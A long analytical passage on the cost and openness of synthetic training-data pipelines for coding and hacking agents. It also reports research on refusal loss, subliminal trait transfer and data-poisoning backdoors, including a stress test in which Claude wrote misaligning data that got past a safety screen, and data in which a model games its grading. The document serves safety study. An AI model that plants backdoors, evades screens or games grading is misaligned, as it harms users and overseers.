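Dropping the tests explains only part of the 57-fold saving over SWE-smith. A SERA trajectory cost 19 cents and a SWE-smith trajectory 52 cents, less than a threefold difference. The rest comes from SERA needing about 320 trajectories instead of 6,400, and the two students in that comparison had different teachers and base models. With the same teacher (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), base model and number of examples, SERA scored 30.0% and SWE-smith 25.3%. Replacing Claude with GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller relative of GLM-4.6, then raised SERA to 38.5%, a larger gain than the change of method had produced.

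None of these prices includes salaries or failed experiments. Dettmers describes two earlier approaches that the team developed and dropped. The paper's analysis of its own reliability covers 234 evaluation runs.

### What the paper, the data and the code each save

Anyone who wants a model as good as SERA-32B can download it for free. If they want to train their own version, perhaps to test a different filter, the released trajectories cut the cost from about $4,300 to $1,400, because they only have to pay for training. The generator code doesn't reduce the computing they need for this.

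A published pipeline saves its users some programming, but probably not very much. Soft Verified Generation consists of a few prompts, a list of functions and a comparison of two patches. The paper reports the discoveries that were expensive to make, some of which raise scores by several points. For example, many trajectories are too long for the student model to read in full. Training on those that nearly fit gave a score of 43.0%, compared with 37.5% when long ones were cut off at random. A reader of the paper can apply that rule without Ai2's code.

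Working code helps most with details that are easy to get wrong. Ai2's SERA model was trained to use one set of tools, and its performance falls sharply if another program presents the same tools in a slightly different format. A mismatch in spacing can make it check the same finished edit repeatedly. Ai2 released a small program that translates between SERA's format and the one used by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A team working only from the paper might take a while to discover why it needed such a program.

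The generator is more useful than the data to someone with their own codebase. No public dataset can include trajectories for a company's private software, but the company can use the generator to make its own. Shen and colleagues tested this approach on three large public projects, training a separate student model on 8,000 trajectories from each.

| Project | Student, 32,000 tokens (%) | Teacher, 32,000 tokens (%) | Student, 64,000 tokens (%) | Teacher, 64,000 tokens (%) |
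|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 52.2 | 51.2 | 56.6 | 58.6 |
| Sympy | 51.1 | 48.9 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| Sphinx | 37.1 | 43.5 | 35.6 | 48.9 |

The student roughly matched a teacher more than three times its size on two projects, but only at the shorter length. Its small leads there are within the normal variation between runs. Qwen3 had also probably seen all three projects in pre-training, so the method may work less well on really private software.

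### Can AI agents rebuild a pipeline without the code?

Published code also saves users less when an AI agent can write its own. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests this ability by giving an agent a base model, one H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours to improve the model's score on a given test. The agent gets no starter code or training data. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results averaged over four small base models and seven tests.

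| Who did the post-training | Weighted average (%) |
|---|---|
| Nobody (the base models) | 7.5 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.6 |
| Claude Code with the open-weight GLM-5.2 | 31.7 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 | 39.0 |
| The models' own developers | 51.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed about two thirds of the gap between the base models and the developers' own versions. At Ai2's assumed price, ten hours on the GPU cost $20, plus the cost of the agent. Someone with access to a good agent can therefore still make progress if a developer publishes only a description. The agents still did far worse than the developers in some areas. On competition mathematics, for example, TrainExplorer reached 11.4%, compared with the developers' 29.2%.

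These agents also depended on what other people had published. According to *ANDES* (2026), standard agents mostly search Hugging Face for existing datasets instead of generating data. An agent that works this way would be affected if developers withheld datasets, but hardly at all if they withheld only a generator.

*ANDES* comes close to measuring the value of a data-synthesis tool. The open-weight model GLM-4.7 struggled to finish the task with a standard harness and no such tool. Its average rose to 33.4%, almost five points above Opus 4.7, when it was given the tool and a new harness. But because the harness changed too, the result doesn't show how much the tool contributed.

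An experiment in *TrainExplorer* suggests that written descriptions help considerably. The system plans its work using a library of more than 300 research papers. On the smallest base model, it averaged 37.8% with the planning stage and 32.5% without it. Part of the difference may come from the planning itself rather than the papers.

### Nemotron-Terminal and OpenSWE

Some kinds of pipeline cost more than SERA. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* describes NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal, which trains agents to work in a computer's command line. Its generator adapts about 226,000 existing mathematics and coding problems to that setting and writes 264,000 new tasks, many of which combine three to five basic skills. Training on the resulting trajectories raised Qwen3-32B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 3.4% to 27.4%. The teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 38.2%.

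NVIDIA's team also saved money on environments by sharing nine ready-made installations among all its tasks, whereas other pipelines build one for every task. Filtering again lowered performance. An 8-billion-parameter student scored 12.4% after training on all the new trajectories and 5.1% after training only on those that passed their tests, probably because the strict filter removed two thirds of the data. The paper gives no cost in dollars, but it reports using 32 GPUs to train the smaller students and 128 for the largest.

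NVIDIA released the models and most of the data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a paper on a later NVIDIA model, describes using the same method to prepare 490,000 examples. The counts for each type of example almost exactly match the original, so the later team seems to have reused the tasks instead of generating new ones.

OpenSWE cost far more to produce than SERA. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe building 45,320 environments for software repair from real changes to public projects. They accepted an environment only if its tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. Construction cost $891,000, or about $20 per environment. They spent another $576,000 on running a teacher in these environments and selecting tasks of suitable difficulty. This second stage left about 13,000 trajectories at $44 each, compared with 4 to 13 cents to generate one of SERA's.

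The extra money may have bought better results. The 32-billion-parameter OpenSWE model scored 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, eight points above SERA's best, although it started from an older Qwen model. This fits the suggestion that verified code matters more as models improve. But the two projects used different teachers and test settings, so the comparison is inconclusive.

### Which part is scarcest

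Recreating the released parts would cost very different amounts.

| Part | Approximate cost to recreate |
|---|---|
| SERA's general set of over 200,000 trajectories | $13,000 to $27,000 at the paper's prices |
| SERA's generator code | A programmer's or an AI agent's time |
| OpenSWE's 45,320 environments | $891,000 |

Data also loses value faster than a generator or an environment. SWE-smith's published trajectories, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote, brought the older Qwen2.5-32B to 32.6%. The same kind of data brought the newer Qwen3-32B to only about 25%, barely above its score without that training. A generator lasts longer because developers can switch it to a newer teacher. An environment lasts longer still, because its tests remain valid whichever model attempts the task, and developers can use it for RL as well as for collecting trajectories. It stops being useful for training once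 models solve the task every time.

Spending by the leading companies also suggests that good environments are the scarcest part in 2026. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year. According to SemiAnalysis, more than 35 companies have sprung up to sell environments, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites, which often cost about $20,000 each. Lambert says prompts with environments designed for later RL are especially hard to get. Poolside's platform covers about a million software projects, yet the company reports that it also used public task sets for RL.

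New tasks are getting cheaper to make, at least for developers who already have environments. *CrossEnv* (2026) describes a generator that combines existing environments into longer tasks, such as ones using data from two different services. Each candidate task eventually takes about 4,000 tokens to produce, which would cost around a cent at GLM-4.6's prices. In a random sample of 100 tasks, every reference solution ran and passed its checks. The low price depends on a larger investment in the first environments, so a public collection of them would let outsiders generate more tasks without that expense.

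### What users still have to find for themselves

Even a complete release like SERA's leaves out several things.

- **A strong base model.** Qwen3-32B could already solve a quarter of the test. Pre-training a model from scratch is far beyond SERA's budget. Poolside used 2,048 GPUs to pre-train the smaller of its two models.
- **A teacher.** GLM-4.5-Air's weights are public, but running it takes eight H100 GPUs, or two in a compressed form. The strongest model need not be the best teacher, as OpenThoughts-Agent showed, but students do seem to need its reasoning. When Ai2's team deleted the reasoning from the trajectories, the student's score fell from 41.0% to 23.0%.
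- **Computing power.** SERA's first few dollars go furthest. Training on 400 trajectories cost $75 and produced a score of 33.5%, while 16,000 cost about $3,000 and produced 46.6%.
- **A way past the teacher.** Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a student can rarely do much better than its teacher, and that further progress at the frontier may require RL.

For an individual, the main bottleneck is computing power. The code is free, and an AI agent can help with unfamiliar parts. An individual can train a useful coding model for a few hundred dollars, but one RL run like SkyRL-Agent's costs over $9,000, and a serious project needs many runs. Individuals also have trouble telling whether a change has worked. Scores in Ai2's experiments typically varied by 1.2 points between identical runs, so detecting a one-point improvement would take about 15 runs.

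A university is more likely to run short of environments and the engineers to maintain them. Ai2's team had enough GPUs to train students but not enough people to run a testing system. Fu and colleagues say that the cost of building environments at scale shuts out most academic groups. A university could probably write its own generator of worked solutions, so releasing a collection of environments like OpenSWE helps it more than releasing another generator.

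A state-backed laboratory could pay $1.47 million to repeat the whole OpenSWE project and hire people who can rebuild a pipeline from a paper. It can also download the same base models and teachers as everyone else. Its main difficulty is surpassing the best open-weight model. No open teacher is good enough for that, so it needs the chips to run RL on a very large model. A published pipeline might save such a laboratory some months of engineering, but it would still have to get the chips elsewhere.

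## Do dangerous abilities and safety training pass through the data?

Most published pipelines teach harmless skills, so the safety case for withholding pipelines rests mainly on those built for a hazardous field and on general ones that someone could adapt to one. A released dataset can also unintentionally pass on hidden traits of the teacher model or examples planted by an attacker. It may also fail to pass on the teacher's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

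### Two pipelines that teach hacking

The clearest examples are in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need nearly the same skills. In August 2025, a team at Amazon published two pipelines for training security agents. Both use capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find hidden text called a flag.

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from 6,188 public accounts in which contestants explain how they solved a challenge. Many of the original challenges no longer run, so the pipeline imitates them. One copy of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, plays a contestant, and another plays the contestant's computer and invents plausible responses. After filtering, the team had 9,464 trajectories. The researchers cite the Persona Hub paper by Ge and colleagues for the idea of giving models personas. That paper did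 not discuss whether its method could help train a model for attacks, though Cyber-Zero needs only two personas and takes little from Persona Hub's collection of a billion.

The other pipeline, which Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, runs 658 real challenges in working environments. Their program sets up each environment in half a second on average, while an expert may need up to an hour. Two open-weight teacher models solved 274 of the challenges, and the team trained student models on just 486 of the successful trajectories.

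| Model | School level (%) | University level (%) | Professional level (%) | All 323 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.8 | 18.2 | 30.0 | 39.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.3 | 14.1 | 17.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, a teacher in both projects | 82.5 | 6.2 | 27.5 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-32B before training | 65.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-32B after Cyber-Zero | 82.4 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 33.4 |
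| Qwen3-32B after CTF-Dojo | 83.5 | 10.4 | 17.5 | 31.9 |

The Cyber-Zero paper describes its student as matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which slightly overstates the result, since the student solved 108 of the 323 tasks and Claude solved 120. The student solved ten more tasks than its own teacher, probably because the copy of DeepSeek-V3 that simulated the computer could read the contestant's account and give hints, which added human expertise to the trajectories. The student still fell well short of the teacher on the professional challenges.

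CTF-Dojo came within 1.5 points of Cyber-Zero with about a twentieth as many trajectories. This fits the earlier evidence that working environments are the most valuable part of a pipeline for agents. The CTF-Dojo team names reinforcement learning (RL) in these environments as the natural next step.

Amazon has put Cyber-Zero's code in a public repository. The Ecosyste.ms directory entry *Cyber-Zero* dates the repository to 28 July 2025 and records 12 copies under other people's accounts. The CTF-Dojo team promised to release its complete source code and data-processing pipeline under an open-source licence.

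Both papers discuss misuse in a short statement near the end. Cyber-Zero acknowledges that people could use the same abilities to attack other people's systems, and that removing the need for real environments may lower the barrier for attackers as well as defenders. CTF-Dojo repeats most of this and calls the spread of advanced hacking ability "not only possible but imminent". Both conclude that open research with suitable safeguards will strengthen security overall. Neither names a safeguard or estimates how much the release adds to what attackers could already do.

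The table allows a rough estimate of the marginal risk. In August 2025, attackers could already run DeepSeek-V3, which scored 30.3%. The better student scored about three points higher and ran on cheaper hardware, so the marginal risk was small by the method of Kapoor and colleagues. It would have been larger if the teacher had been closed. The team avoided models from OpenAI and Anthropic because the providers' terms restrict distillation, so those terms affected the choice of teacher but did not prevent the pipeline.

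### Does training in ordinary coding teach hacking?

If training on general skills also improves hazardous ones, the distinction between general and hazardous pipelines means little. The Cyber-Zero experiments suggest that narrow training in software repair did not help with cybersecurity tasks. Zhuo and colleagues tested two SWE-agent-LM models, which other researchers had trained on software repair starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 coding models. The smaller one solved no tasks, and the larger one averaged 12.7%, compared with 23.2% for a Qwen2.5 model of the same size without that training.

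After training on Cyber-Zero's data, the smaller repair model scored 16.7%, about the same as an ordinary Qwen2.5 model trained on the same data (16.8%). The larger one scored 26.3%, compared with 27.9% for its ordinary counterpart. Earlier training in software repair therefore helped neither model. The smaller model had apparently become so used to one kind of task that it failed to follow other instructions, though the larger one could still follow basic ones. Skills learned from a broader pipeline such as OpenThoughts-Agent might transfer better to other tasks, as the model trained on its data also improved at medical and financial tasks.

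Later projects have gone further in teaching models security skills directly. Li, W and colleagues (2026) report in *Feyospace-v1* that an independent team of seven people produced 164,269 trajectories, about 17 times as many as Cyber-Zero, and reached 63.24% on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 security tasks. *CyberFactory* (2026), which leans towards defence, describes an open-source recipe for training models to detect vulnerabilities, write patches and answer security questions. Its developers also released a trained model, OpenAegis. Attackers also start by detecting flaws, so even this narrower choice of tasks does not completely separate defensive from offensive uses.

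### How far open models lag in hacking

Few attackers would train a small student model if they could download something stronger. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. It matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That lag is about twice the one Raschka measured for general ability.

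Government testers found similar gaps for the previous generation of open models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. The AISI and Epoch AI figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened again between July and October.

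Open models now trail very capable ones by half a year. Epoch AI's findings page *Open-weight models* describes an experiment on Firefox, whose developers publish security fixes before users get them in an update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Shevlane and Dafoe had considered software a favourable case for defenders because automatic updates can deliver a patch quickly, but that advantage shrinks when an attacker can learn from the patch before the update arrives.

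Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, so Z.ai did not rely only on copying answers for this ability. Withholding worked solutions would do little to slow a developer that trains this way.

### Whether a teacher's refusals carry over

A student trained on a teacher's text learns to refuse only if the text contains refusals, and most pipelines remove them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can't show the student how the teacher would have answered requests it never received. In the bus example, the prompts are all about arithmetic. If the teacher did refuse one, the filter would discard the reply because it doesn't end in 18. Cyber-Zero keeps a trajectory only if it recovers the correct flag, so the data would not include cases where the teacher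 declined to continue.

The student may instead keep whatever safety training it had, but fine-tuning tends to weaken that too. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo before and after fine-tuning it on the mostly harmless Alpaca data. The model gave fully harmful answers to fewer than 6% of dangerous requests before the fine-tuning and more than 30% afterwards.

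Reasoning data has a similar effect. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou et al., 2025) found that a large student distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did worse on safety tests than the Llama model it was built from. DeepSeek had selected the training examples for reasoning and general usefulness, and a student can lose earlier safety training when the new data doesn't reinforce it.

Finished open-weight models refuse far less often than closed ones. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

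This is weak evidence that ability passed from Claude to GLM without the refusals. Anthropic accuses Zhipu of distilling Claude, but the exchanges it counted took place over 17 days in June and July, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. The company may also have chosen to train its model to refuse less. Claude's refusals have a drawback, because a security team trying to test its own systems would have run into them too.

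A publisher could add examples of refusals to a dataset, which would help honest users who want a safe student model, but anyone who doesn't want those examples can delete them before training. Finished models have broadly the same weakness. AISI reports that people can often reverse refusal training easily once weights are public. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judge that model's safeguards too weak to limit misuse.

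### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Refusals tend to vanish because they are visible and the filter removes them. Other traits can pass to a student through text that shows no visible sign of them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A student trained only on these lists sometimes picked up the obsession, and answered a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

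Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by assuming that the teacher and student start from the same weights. The core of the argument takes a few lines. Call the shared starting weights θ₀ and the teacher's weights θ₀ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For some input, let g be the gradient, which records how much the output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·δ. One small step of training towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

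Δ = η (g·δ) g

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

Δ·δ = η (g·δ)²

Because a square is never negative, each small step moves the student towards the teacher's weights or leaves it no further away. This is true whatever the input is about, so a list of numbers works as well as a conversation about cats. If the student started from different weights, its gradient would have no fixed relation to δ, so the overlap could be positive or negative.

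Experiments support much of this account. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a preference for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer between two unrelated families of models. For instance, a Qwen student trained on numbers generated by an OLMo teacher chose the tiger 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4% before training.

The signal is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that it depends on a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Hiding these from the student mostly removes the effect. Shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text also destroys it, according to earlier results collected in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026).

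*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) studied models before any assistant training and found that subliminal learning did not require teacher and student to share starting weights, training text, size or architecture. Transfer between two models was sometimes stronger in one direction than in the other. The experiments also contradict the idea that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. The negative result with Qwen and OLMo came from assistant models, so both findings may be correct. Using a different teacher makes hidden transfer less likely but does not seem to rule it out.

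Subliminal learning can transfer abilities as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained on unrelated data improved from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% at counting letters. A harder skill, predicting the output of a small random neural network, transferred to a significant extent only when the student had access to the teacher's probabilities. The students always performed worse than their teachers. There are much easier ways to give a model hacking abilities, so subliminal learning matters more as a source of accidents than as a way to transfer abilities deliberately.

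An accident is most likely when the teacher and student come from the same original model. Tencent's pipeline used GPT-4o to teach Qwen2, and OpenThoughts-Agent used GLM-4.7 to teach Qwen3, so the risk is lower for both. Pipelines in which a model learns from its own output lack this protection. A publisher also can't control which model other people train on its data. If a fine-tuned Qwen3 with an undetected fault generated a dataset, many users will probably train Qwen3 on that dataset.

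### Poison that works only when diluted

An attacker can plant a trait on purpose, usually a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until a particular word or feature, the trigger, appears in the prompt. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which mixing suspect data with plenty of clean data strengthened the poison, although developers might expect dilution to weaken it.

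In the main experiment, a Qwen3-8B teacher with instructions to speak German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a student trained on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names. A student trained on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names.

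| Experiment | Trait after poisoned data alone (%) | Trait with clean data added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| German replies to "Michael" | 0 | 72.0 |
| Replies in a 19th-century persona to "Michael" | 8.1 | 71.9 |
| Misaligned replies under a special instruction | 6.7 | 15.7 |
| Handwritten digits with a white corner misread as 7 | 9.8 | 60.5 |

The persona came from training on outdated names for American birds. The misaligned replies came from training on examples in which a model games its grading. These replies became more common when the model was given the instruction that had accompanied those examples, and less so with a similar instruction. With an ordinary instruction, their rate stayed close to the untrained model's. The effect does not depend on subliminal learning, since the bird names came from an old book and the digits involve a simple image classifier.

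Clarke and colleagues explain the pattern by how the student assigns credit for the trait. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the student can't tell which of them goes with German. If, to use invented numbers, it attributes 90% of the trait to the task and 10% to the name, then mentioning Michael in a question about something else triggers only the 10%, which is too little to change the language of the reply. The clean lists show that the number task often occurs without the trait, so training lowers the task's share towards zero and the name has to account for nearly all of the trait.

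Several checks support this explanation. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, and training on twenty times as many produced at most 4% German. The backdoor did not form when the poisoned examples left out the name. In a training set of fixed size, the effect peaked when 30% of the examples were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were. Google's Gemma model was an exception, as it learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned examples without any clean data.

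A dataset that passes every test by itself can still create a backdoor when a user combines it with another, which is awkward for anyone who publishes or reuses data. Combining datasets is normal practice. OpenThoughts-Agent's best recipe, for example, mixed four sources. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, unrelated instruction data weakened the effect but did not fully remove it.

Screening the text also has limits. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen but still make a small research model misaligned. Claude was allowed repeated attempts against the screen and eventually succeeded, mainly by writing fiction and role-play. This was a deliberate stress test on a small model, and it doesn't show that such data is already circulating.

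*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, an online research post, describes another attack that worked across different models and that even strong filtering did little to stop. The poisoned data made a model favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. The researchers could not produce the reverse association, so the attack doesn't work for every combination. They also found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. If success depends on the proportion of poisoned examples, an attacker would need to plant far more of them in a large popular dataset than in a small one.

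### Easier to inspect, and easier to tamper with

Outsiders can search a published dataset for dangerous or planted material, as they can for leaked test questions. If a student model misbehaves, they can look for the examples responsible. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tests one way to do this. It compares how training on the insecure code in a model's dataset would change the model's weights with how training on the model's later harmful answers would change them.

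Publication gives an attacker similar advantages. Anyone can download a dataset, alter a few thousand rows and upload the result under a similar name. If the publisher accepts contributions, an attacker may be able to add poisoned rows to the original instead. An attacker can also practise against a published filter, as Claude did in the stress test, but learns little about a private one without being able to submit data to it and see the result. Someone who wants to poison a company's private dataset has to get inside the company, or plant the material in public sources and hope the company collects it.

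A publisher can fairly easily help users detect altered copies by posting a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. A matching checksum shows that the file is the one the publisher released, but it can't reveal poisoned data that entered earlier, through a compromised teacher model or a planted web page.

Releasing the generator helps with that problem. A suspicious user can run it with a different teacher and compare the two students, or have another model paraphrase the data, which should remove most subliminal signals. Users should also test the mixture they train on, because testing each dataset separately would have missed the German backdoor.

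### Filtering biology out of pre-training

Developers of open-weight models can also try to keep the student from ever learning certain facts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a test in which researchers removed text related to biological weapons from the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their filter flagged documents containing suspicious terms, then had a classifier judge those documents more carefully. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

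The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subjects, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on related text, the models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after pre-training had generally failed within a few dozen steps. Filtering therefore addresses the main weakness of refusals, since removing them doesn't give a user access to knowledge the model never had.

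The protection has limits that matter for synthetic data. A filtered model could still use dangerous information when somebody put it in the prompt or gave the model a search tool. The 300 million tokens the researchers tested is also a small amount for a modern pipeline. Ai2 generated about 230 million tokens of mathematics problems for a single model, OLMo 2. A generator using a teacher model that can supply the removed material could produce many times more than the researchers tested. However, an attacker would first need such a teacher, and could then often use it directly.

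Filtering also has to happen before pre-training, so it doesn't help a university that fine-tunes Qwen3. Removing hazardous subjects from a fine-tuning dataset avoids adding to the student model's knowledge of them but leaves whatever the base model already knew. Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking, because knowledge of dangerous pathogens appears in a fairly small set of specialised documents, while hacking skills overlap with the ordinary programming that developers most want their models to learn.

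## What developers released or withheld, and whether withholding delayed anyone

Developers have some reason to withhold a dataset that carries hidden traits or covers hazardous subjects. But in the best-known cases since 2023, they seldom cited danger when they withheld synthetic data, and outsiders rebuilt much of it within months.

### Alpaca: publishing with written reasons

In March 2023, a Stanford team released Alpaca and explained why in the same post. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 instructions and answers generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The team started from 175 examples written by people and spent under $500 on OpenAI's API and under $100 on training. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times. Gudibande and colleagues later showed that raters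 in such comparisons can favor style over accuracy, so the two models were probably less equal than this result suggests.

The team published the data and the code that generated it. They recognised that the recipe showed what was feasible and could help more people, including bad actors, build harmful models. They thought it might also prompt work on defences, especially by academics, who until then had no comparable model to study. They judged that the benefits to research outweighed the risks "of this particular release". They added that once the recipe was public, releasing the data, weights and training code would add little risk because the recipe was so simple.

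That last step is a marginal-risk argument, made about a year before Kapoor and colleagues set out their six-step method. It is reasonable, but it makes the whole justification depend on the decision to publish the recipe, which the team made by judgement, without measuring anything.

Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research because LLaMA's licence was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms prohibited developing competing models, and they had not built adequate safety protections for general use. They also waited for guidance from Meta before releasing the weights. The project's tatsu-lab repository later offered a file of the differences between the two models' weights, which let people who already had LLaMA's weights reconstruct Alpaca's.

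The team also ran a public demo with a content filter and a watermark on its output, then took it down because of hosting costs and the filter's failings. The team could no longer control the data and code, which stayed public, and had acknowledged from the start that people who trained their own models could avoid both the filter and the watermark.

### Orca and the volunteers who rebuilt its data

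In June 2023, Microsoft researchers published a paper on Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4's step-by-step explanations. According to Weights & Biases' *Microsoft Publishes Orca*, GPT-4 rated Orca's answers at 95% of the quality of ChatGPT's and 85% of the quality of GPT-4's, and Microsoft planned to make the model open source. The researchers withheld the training data but described how they made it. They took problems from FLAN, a public collection of language tasks, and asked OpenAI's models to explain the answers.

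Volunteers followed that description to build OpenOrca, a dataset of about a million answers from GPT-4 and 3.2 million from GPT-3.5. The history of one copy, agie-ai's *Open-Orca-OpenOrca*, includes files dated 22 July 2023, less than seven weeks after the paper. The volunteers trained their first test model on less than a tenth of their data, which took under a day and cost less than $200. They reported that it achieved about 60% of the improvement claimed for Orca.

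The rebuild also turned up a possible error in the paper. The Microsoft team reported using 150,000 problems of one type, but the volunteers could find only about 75,000 in FLAN and suspected that the paper's description was incomplete or wrong. Anyone with the original data could have settled the question quickly.

In *Dolphin*, Hartford announced another dataset based on the Orca paper, along with models he called "uncensored", which usually means the developer has removed refusals from the training data. He released the dataset under a licence that allows commercial use. Microsoft kept control of its own data by withholding it, but had no control over the versions others made from its description or the safeguards they left out.

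Microsoft was more open with a later pipeline, AgentInstruct, which turns raw documents and code files into both questions and answers. Microsoft described the pipeline, used it to create 25 million training pairs, and later published about a million of them.

### phi: "for proprietary reasons"

Another Microsoft team gave an explicit reason for withholding its method. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes phi-1, a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on less than 7 billion tokens. Most of these came from existing code that the team filtered for educational value. GPT-3.5 wrote the rest: under a billion tokens of Python textbooks and about 180 million tokens of exercises. The model scored 50.6% on HumanEval, compared with 47% for GPT-3.5 and 67% for GPT-4. It scored 29% before training on the exercises, so a small synthetic dataset accounted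 for much of the result.

The team released the model but omitted some details of how they generated the data, "for proprietary reasons". They disclosed that they varied the data mainly by specifying a topic and an audience for each textbook and a function name for each exercise. A reader could understand the approach but would have to work out the prompts and topics independently.

The missing details were probably valuable. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes phi-1.5, for which the team generated about 20 billion more tokens from 20,000 carefully chosen topics. The team wrote that making a good dataset takes repeated revision and a deep understanding of gaps in a model's knowledge, as well as computing power. On its page for the paper, Microsoft presents phi-1.5 as a way for researchers to study safety problems such as toxic language and social bias. Outsiders could test phi-1.5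 for these problems but could not trace them to particular training examples.

In February 2024, about five months after phi-1.5, Hugging Face released Cosmopedia, a public counterpart to phi-1.5's training data. The repository contains the prompts, the generation code and the programs that removed leaked test questions and duplicates. The dataset has 25 billion tokens and took more than 10,000 H100 hours to generate, which would cost over $20,000 at the $2 an hour that Ai2 assumed for SERA. A small model trained on Cosmopedia performed worse than phi-1.5, perhaps because of the teacher model, the topics or the prompts.

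Microsoft's secrecy may explain only part of the five months. Hugging Face used Mixtral, an open-weight model released in December 2023, as its teacher, so the team may have been waiting for a good enough open teacher as much as for a recipe.

Microsoft continued to publish principles rather than data. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model whose pre-training relied heavily on synthetic datasets. It explains that the data should cover every subtopic of a field and include edge cases, and that synthetic text can introduce a subject gradually. Other developers found that they could make useful synthetic data without knowing Microsoft's prompts by having a model rephrase existing web pages. DatologyAI, which sells training data, contrasts this approach, used in NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset, with the phi approach of having a large model write new text.

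### DeepSeek-R1: the teacher without the lessons

In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and six smaller models distilled from it, but not the dataset used to train the smaller models. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this dataset contains 804,745 examples averaging about 5,400 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. Almost half of the examples are mathematics and about a quarter are programming. The company wrote that it was releasing the smaller models to widen access to powerful AI while using less energy.

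A revised version of the paper says that DeepSeek is releasing its fine-tuning and RL data, but has only "xxx" where the address should be. The reviewers received the data as an attachment. In the version published in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the data statement offers "data samples" and RL prompts, with statistics on the complete process. Neither statement gives a reason for withholding anything, so they don't show whether DeepSeek's motive was commercial, legal or lack of time.

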